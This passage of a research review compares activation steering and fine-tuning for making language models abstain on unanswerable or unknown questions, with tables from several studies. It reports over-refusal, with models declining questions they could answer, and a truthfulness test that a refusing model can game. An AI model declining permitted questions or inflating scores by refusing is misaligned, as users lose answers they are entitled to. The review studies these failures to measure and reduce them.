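These figures leave out the answerable questions. On Llama, the direction made from SQuAD flagged 97.9% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, but also 83.6% of the answerable ones. The macro F1 score, which gives answerable and unanswerable questions equal weight, is a fairer measure. These are averages of the published scores over both models:

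| Macro F1 | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 87.1 | 67.3 |
| Direction, original cutoff | 83.1 | 70.8 |
| Direction, new cutoff for each dataset | – | 80.5 |

By this measure, the direction leads the classifier by only 3.5 points on new datasets. Telling the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer scored 73.9, so with its original cutoff the direction did slightly worse on new datasets than this instruction, which needs no training examples.

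Much of the trouble comes from the cutoff. In the three-dimensional example, suppose another dataset's longer passages raise every score by 2. The two questions now score 5 and 7, so a cutoff of 4 flags both, even though the unanswerable one still scores higher. A cutoff of 6 would separate them again.

The opposite shift happened when Lavi and colleagues applied Llama's MuSiQue direction to SQuAD:

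| MuSiQue direction on SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| New cutoff | 78.1% | 13.0% |

The direction still separated the two kinds of question fairly well, but nearly all SQuAD questions scored below the cutoff that suited MuSiQue.

Finding the new cutoff requires labeled questions from the new dataset. Lavi and colleagues used 800, half answerable and half unanswerable. Far fewer would probably be enough to set a single cutoff, but they didn't test this. A developer with 800 labeled questions could also make a new direction, or adjust the classifier's cutoff, which might improve the classifier's score too. So the score of 80.5 shows that the direction carries over well, but it doesn't show that a developer could use it on new material without labels.

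They also tested the directions on two sets of questions with other defects. On SelfAware, the F1 scores ranged from 46 to 57 with the original cutoffs and from 71 to 79 with new ones. On CREPE, a set of forum questions with false premises, they ranged from 36 to 46 with the original cutoffs and from 59 to 62 with new ones. If these are macro-averages like the main results, random guessing would score a little under 50, so the signal for false premises is weak. Wagner's probes did similarly poorly on false-premise questions from Reddit. SelfAware's higher scores may partly reflect its subject matter, since questions about philosophy differ from its answerable questions in topic as well as answerability.

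### From missing passages to unknown people

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested individual sparse autoencoder features as detectors of unanswerable questions. From about 131,000 features for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, they picked those that best separated answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions. The best were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the full activations.

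They then tested the features and the probe on four other kinds of question. Both did well at detecting equations with an undefined variable. Some features matched the probe on another set of questions about passages, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions.

One test depended on what the model knew about people. The prompt mentioned an article about an actor, either a real one such as Gerard Butler or an invented one such as "Tania Scott", and asked whether the model knew the actor's age. At layer 31, a few of the SQuAD features did reasonably well on this test, but the probe did poorly. At layer 20, almost all of the SQuAD features failed. When the researchers searched layer 20 using the actor questions themselves, they found good features for the task, so the information was present, but the search using SQuAD's examples of missing passages had not found those features.

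The probe's results on new datasets also varied widely depending on which SQuAD examples it was trained on. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on other datasets. Misplaced cutoffs may again explain some of these failures, because Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy with cutoffs fitted to SQuAD.

### What a constant push does

Lavi and colleagues also added their directions, which can be used to detect unanswerable questions, to the activations for every question. At twice the normal strength, the models abstained on almost every question, with averages of 96.8% for the unanswerable ones and 95.2% for the answerable ones. At the same strength in the opposite direction, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. (The strength presumably multiplies the original vector. The published formula first scales the vector to length one, but Gemma's scores run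 into the tens of thousands, so adding two units would hardly matter.)

Steering can work by changing very few entries in a model's activation vector. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for single entries, or neurons, that separate ambiguous questions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", from clear versions that name the country. They identified one such neuron each in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons stood out in two datasets, and classifiers using only these neurons were 89 to 97% accurate.

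Next, they steered the models on ambiguous questions the models normally answered. Changing only the selected neurons made the models abstain on 12 to 52% of the questions, compared with 54 to 93% for changing the whole vector. Changing Llama's three neurons still made it abstain on about half of the questions when the vector was made from the other dataset.

The evidence that these neurons represent ambiguity is weaker. The clear version of each question usually adds words, often a date or a place, so a neuron that responded to length or to such details could also distinguish the two versions. The steered models also gave reasons for declining that had little to do with ambiguity. When asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, Gemma's response was that it had no access to real-time information. Steering may have triggered a general tendency to decline. Zhang, Duan and colleagues did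 not report how often the steered models declined clear questions.

### Vectors for missing facts

Most of these vectors are based on defects in the question or the passage, but some are based on whether the model knows the answer, as R-Tuning's labels are. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) sorts questions into known and unknown and compares the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the question. The model has not yet answered at that point, so the vector reflects whether the question is familiar, not whether a particular answer is right. The method makes one vector that pushes the model to abstain on unknown questions and another that pushes it to answer known ones.

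Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured which errors such a vector prevents. They gave 4,000 PopQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which could reply "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and five sampled ones to each question, and the researchers contrasted questions that had a correct answer among the six with those that had none. They set the steering strength by the average KL divergence it caused in next-token predictions on unrelated sentences, so that a vector couldn't look better just by disturbing the model more.

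Steering the model toward "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 points on uncertain errors, where the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of the five samples. Abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors, where the model repeated its wrong answer in at least four. Cheang and colleagues found much the same weakness in fine-tuned models. Steering also rarely corrected a wrong answer, even when one of the samples had been right.

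Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether the best detector makes the best steering vector. They compared a range of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v is the mean difference, Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which questions of the same kind differ widely. When λ is very large, w(λ) points along v. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detector had a smaller λ than the best steering vector in all three models. For "unknown", the two λ values were less clearly separated.

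A linear map fitted on unrelated text also carried truthfulness and sentiment directions from one model to another. The transferred detectors kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detectors. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the detectors did.

The scoring method can exaggerate a steering vector's effect. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) added the unknown-entity feature found by Ferrando and colleagues while a model answered 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316 when whole replies were scored, but a rule that matched set phrases counted 369 after steering. The test included no answerable questions as controls.

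### Conditional steering

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, made the strength of the push depend on the question. They worked mainly with LLaVA 1.6 7B, which answers questions about images. To make unanswerable examples, they swapped the image, asked about an absent object, added a false premise or removed the correct option. They then found sparse autoencoder features that were most active when the model rightly abstained and others that were most active when it answered correctly. The steering vector v adds the first kind and subtracts the second. A gate g between 0 and 1 scales it for each question:

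h′ = h + g · v, with g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

Here u is the average strength of the abstention features at the end of the prompt. τ is the midpoint between the average of u on examples where the model abstained and its average on examples where it answered. T is a quarter of the gap between those averages.

Suppose the gate used only the strongest feature, which averaged 19.87 on the first group and 4.53 on the second. Then τ is 12.20 and T is 3.84. A question at the first average gets a gate of 0.88, and one at the second gets 0.12, so a typical answerable question still receives about an eighth of the push. These gate values would be the same for any other pair of averages, because τ and T are defined from the averages.

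One of the tests, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the model answered the first correctly and abstained on the second. The last column shows the best result from withholding answers when a measure of the model's confidence was low.

| Defect | No steering | Gated steering | Confidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image doesn't fit the question | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
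| Options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Correct option is missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |

Steering helped with all three defects but beat the confidence cutoff on only one. Compared with the cutoff, it did worst when the correct option was missing, even though the examples used to find the features included this defect. Hasanov and colleagues kept only the unanswerable examples on which the model already abstained, so few examples with a missing correct option may have remained.

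On UNK-VQA, another set of image questions, gated steering raised the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions from 35.2 to 38.7. Adding a fixed amount to the score of the "unanswerable" option, which requires no internal features, reached 38.0 at the setting that scored best on the test questions. Using the model's internal signals therefore gave a small advantage here.

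The same study shows that steering with a constant vector fails when the vector is too strong. With an ordinary vector added at layer 16, without the sparse autoencoder, raising the strength from 1 to 5 increased correct abstentions on UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions from 65.1% to 99.5% but reduced correct answers on the answerable ones from 22.1% to 0.1%.

For text, Hasanov and colleagues found features in Qwen3.5 2B using the spoiled math problems of Song and colleagues. On three other sets of math questions, steering raised the harmonic mean from 71.1 to 77.6 on average, slightly above the 76.1 of the best confidence cutoff. On MuSiQue, simpler methods did better than steering. They suggest that features read at the end of the prompt capture defects visible in the problem, whereas a gap in MuSiQue may emerge only as the model combines facts from several passages.

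Sadeghi and Becker tried a stricter gate, steering the model only on questions that their detector flagged as unknown. To pass their test, the gate had to keep at least 80% of the added abstention on uncertain errors and eliminate at least half of the over-refusal on questions the model had answered correctly. The gate protected correct answers, but it passed the test only on Qwen. On Llama and Gemma, it presumably also blocked too many of the abstentions that steering was meant to produce.

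## Which generalizes better in direct comparison, steering or fine-tuning?

A fair comparison of steering with fine-tuning needs the same models, the same test questions and, ideally, the same training examples. Most studies of abstention vectors don't include a tuned model. Itai and colleagues tested only steering, as did Sadeghi and Becker, while Hasanov and colleagues compared steering with instructions and confidence cutoffs. Son and colleagues steered models that they had tuned with CRaFT, but did not compare the two methods as alternatives. No study seems to have compared refusal-aware tuning with a run-time steering vector on SelfAware or AbstentionBench. Results from separate papers can't replace such a comparison, because their models and data differ too much.

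### Missing facts

The closest thing to a direct test on questions outside a model's knowledge is in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*. It compares three kinds of fine-tuning with a hybrid method, CASAL, which uses steering only during training. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known if at least seven were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. They took the vector v that points from the known questions to the unknown ones and used it to set targets for the activations a at one layer:

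- target for an unknown question = a + αv
- target for a known question = a − αv

Here α sets the strength. They then trained part of that one layer to minimize the squared distance between its activations and the targets, and put the layer back into the model.

This doesn't produce a constant push. Suppose a question's activations imply a probability p that it is unknown, with the two groups counted equally. The shift with the lowest expected squared distance is

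p · αv − (1 − p) · αv = (2p − 1) · αv

A question with p = 0.9 gets 80% of the full push toward abstaining, one with p = 0.5 gets no push, and one with p = 0.1 gets 80% of the full push toward answering. A flexible enough layer would therefore act like gated steering, but the developer can run the tuned model like any other.

The researchers trained on TriviaQA and tested on both TriviaQA and EntityQA, a set of questions about entities such as films and songs. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

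| TriviaQA → EntityQA | Unknown questions answered wrongly | Known questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 30.6% → 23.1% | 21.2% → 29.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 20.6% → 18.3% | 13.9% → 22.0% |
| GRPO | 14.0% → 12.8% | 21.4% → 17.3% |
| CASAL | 18.2% → 11.7% | 9.3% → 13.8% |

CASAL made about half as many mistakes of each kind as supervised tuning on the new dataset, but it was already that far ahead on TriviaQA. The sum of the two error rates in each row goes from 51.8 to 53.0 for supervised tuning and from 27.5 to 25.5 for CASAL, so both methods carried over almost completely, and CASAL was ahead because it had learned the task better in the first place. Its lead over GRPO on EntityQA is less certain, because GRPO's rates have margins of error of four to six points.

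The lead was also smaller in two milder tests. CASAL's combined rate was 6 points better than the next-best method's when the researchers trained on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions and tested on its web questions. It was less than 2 points better when they trained on one group of PopQA questions and tested on another. The paper's most striking figure, a fall in wrong answers on EntityQA from 50.7% to 11.7%, is unreliable because the starting value seems to be copied from the TriviaQA web results.

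An ordinary steering vector, added at run time, reduced wrong answers to unknown questions about as much as CASAL did. But unlike CASAL, it also made the model less accurate on questions it had previously answered correctly, as one would expect when the same vector is added for every question.

### Assigned topics

The most systematic comparison, *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024), made models decline questions about harmless topics they know well, such as rivers, rather than questions they can't answer. Its benchmark, SELECT, arranges 394 concepts in a hierarchy. A model made to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. Generalization is the share of questions about narrower concepts that the model declines, and specificity is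 the share of questions about broader and neighboring concepts that it doesn't decline.

The steering was conditional, with one vector to detect the assigned topic and another to push the model to refuse. The table averages results over the four open models on which Vasisht and colleagues ran every method. The last column is the refusal rate on narrower concepts minus the rate on broader and neighboring ones.

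| Method | Declined, assigned concept | Generalization | Specificity | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.5% | 54.1% | 79.3% | 33 points |
| Instruction with worked examples | 92.2% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 39 points |
| Conditional steering | 87.2% | 60.7% | 86.4% | 47 points |
| Supervised tuning | 86.7% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 49 points |
| Supervised, then preference tuning | 63.1% | 46.1% | 85.1% | 31 points |

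Supervised tuning and steering were almost level at separating questions a model should decline from those it should answer. Each produced the larger difference in refusal rates between the two kinds of question on two of the four models, and the tuned models declined more questions of both kinds. Vasisht and colleagues concluded that supervised tuning offered the best trade-off, because its generalization and specificity were only 10 points apart, compared with 26 for steering. But the gap between those scores is a poor measure of discrimination, since a model that declined half of all questions at random would score 50% on both.

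With Llama 3.1 8B, steering also weakened as concepts got further from the assigned one, while tuning held steady or improved. But the tuned model had an advantage in this test of generalization, because its training set included 20 questions about narrower concepts as well as 20 about the assigned concept. The steering method's detector learned from 20 questions about the assigned concept and 20 unrelated ones. Its cutoff may have been too high for a narrow question, such as one about a particular river. A lower cutoff would have improved generalization but reduced specificity.

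The ranking changed when the assigned topic combined two concepts, as in "water bodies in England". Models with supervised tuning then refused about 90% of questions about narrower topics, but also 52% of the questions they should have answered, so the difference between the two rates fell from 49 points to 38. These models may have learned to refuse any question that involved either concept. Steering had the smallest gap between generalization and specificity in this test, and its refusal rate on the assigned topics barely changed.

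### Images that don't contain the answer

Suresh and colleagues compared instructions, four kinds of post-training and a steering vector on the same 900 questions, none of which could be answered from the accompanying image. The post-training methods included ORPO and SimPO, which are variants of preference tuning. They used 10,000 examples for post-training and 5,000 of those to build the vector, so the amounts of data were closer than in SELECT.

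| Refusal rate | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Instruction to refuse if evidence is lacking | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Steering | 21.9% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Supervised tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| Direct preference optimization | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

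Supervised tuning and ORPO had by far the largest effects, but on the two InternVL3 models they also produced the most replies that both refused and attempted an answer. In the worse of two prompt conditions, these made up 18 to 31% of replies after supervised tuning and 13 to 33% after ORPO. Steering did slightly better than SimPO on all three models, but much worse than a one-sentence instruction.

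The steering effect was small but consistent. Suresh and colleagues built each vector from prompts with no added instruction and used it, at the same layer and strength, under seven prompt conditions. Refusal rose by 1.1 to 15.1 points across all 21 combinations of model and condition, and the rise was statistically significant in 20. In the two conditions where they also tried a random vector and one made from shuffled labels, the real vector raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than either. The vectors therefore carried over to new instructions, but the researchers tested the tuned models under only two of the conditions, so the study doesn't show which method carries over better.

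It can't show which method discriminates better either, because the only answerable requests on which it measured refusal asked for descriptions of images. Neither the steered nor the tuned models refused any of these, and neither did significantly worse on MMMU, a general exam with images. Suresh and colleagues built the vector by comparing unanswerable questions that the original model declined with unanswerable questions it answered, so the vector may represent an inclination to refuse more than the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. The vector had the least effect on subjective and philosophical questions, where it raised refusal by only 1.6 to 2.6 points without an added instruction.

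### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

The amount of training data can determine which method does better. In SELECT, supervised tuning used 1,920 examples and the detector used 40 questions. With the CASAL method, 640 examples were enough to match or beat fine-tuning on 12,800, so a test with 640 examples would make fine-tuning look weak even if it caught up with more data. Researchers can test each method at several training set sizes to account for this.

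Steering strength causes a similar problem. Vasisht and colleagues chose it by trial and error, and Suresh and colleagues chose it on 250 validation questions. Stronger steering would probably have raised refusal in both studies. Fine-tuning settings, such as the number of passes and the share of "I don't know" labels, also change how often a model abstains. Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. Researchers could extend this comparison to tuned models by measuring the same disturbance in them. Sadeghi and Becker warn, though, that equal disturbance on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task.

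Whether the steering is conditional matters just as much. The SELECT results depend on a detector as well as on the steering itself, so if a steered model answers a question about the Nile, the detector may have missed the question. Constant steering has no detector, so a finding about one kind of steering may not apply to the other.

The comparison also depends on which method may adjust to the new data. The directions found by Lavi and colleagues carried over well only with a new cutoff for each dataset, which required labeled questions. A tuned model that gets no such adjustment is at a disadvantage. Hasanov and colleagues chose confidence cutoffs for UNK-VQA on that dataset's own validation questions, but for their text tests they chose them on the synthetic math problems they had used to find features, which is a stricter test of transfer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applies a stricter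 test to steering itself, fixing the layer and the strength before applying a hallucination vector to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The vector moved the models in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions.

Unequal answer rates can make steering, like tuning, look better than it is. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a truthfulness test that counts refusals as true, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. One standard steering method raised Llama 2 7B's score on this test, but 31% of the steered model's replies were refusals. When replies also had to be informative, the model's score fell sharply.

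### A ranking that flips

Suppose we give 100 questions from a new dataset to a tuned model and to a steered one. The numbers are invented.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 40 | 33 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Steered model, weak push | 70 | 48 | 22 | 31.4% |
| Steered model, stronger push | 40 | 35 | 5 | 12.5% |

Steering looks better than tuning when both models answer the same number of questions. If we strengthen the push until the steered model answers 40 questions, as the tuned model does, it gives two more correct answers and two fewer wrong ones. Tuning looks better in the first two rows, where its answers are wrong about half as often, but there the steered model answered 30 more questions, which were presumably harder for it. The ranking changes even though neither model has learned anything new.

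We could also match the rates the other way, by raising the probability of "I don't know" above which the tuned model declines to answer. If it then answered 70 questions and got 50 right and 20 wrong, tuning would be better at that rate, so a comparison should cover several answer rates. Matching them requires only a count of the questions each model answers, not reference answers, so it gives neither method information about which answers are correct.

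### The best case for each

Fine-tuning can learn rules that a single direction can't express. Suppose a question asks about someone's job in either 2019 or 2020, and the passage covers only one of those years. The model should abstain if the years differ. Let q and d be the years in the question and the passage, written as 0 for 2019 and 1 for 2020, and suppose the activations contain only these two numbers. A direction gives each case the score

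s = w₁q + w₂d

The two matching cases score 0 and w₁ + w₂, and the two mismatched cases score w₁ and w₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so no cutoff can have both mismatches above it and both matches below it. Fine-tuning can change several layers so that the model computes whether the years match. A direction would be enough only if an earlier layer had already computed this.

Studies of tasks other than abstention suggest that this extra flexibility can help, though less than one might expect. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways to make Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their responses. Against steering with sparse autoencoder features, LoRA won 82.5% of comparisons, steering with a simple mean difference won 61.6%, and ReFT-r1, which steers along a direction learned by training, won 88.0%. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), steering vectors trained with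 reinforcement learning improved models' math about as much as full fine-tuning in nearly every case, and LoRA usually closed any remaining gap. Tests that steer with a mean difference may therefore underestimate what steering can do.

A tuned model also runs on ordinary software, while conditional steering has to read and change the model's activations for every question.

The main advantage of steering is that a developer can change its strength without retraining, or remove the vector and get the original model back. Some kinds of tuning are much harder to adjust. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models with TruthRL using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the answer rates differed by less than five points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Other tuned models offer some control, for example through the probability of a refusal token, and a developer can detach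 a LoRA adapter almost as easily as a vector.

A vector may also keep working after the model is changed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test of an honesty vector taken from a model before it was fine-tuned on harmful data. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4%. The test measures whether a model lies, not whether it abstains when it doesn't know. If abstention vectors also kept working, a developer could use one to restore abstention after ordinary fine-tuning had weakened it.
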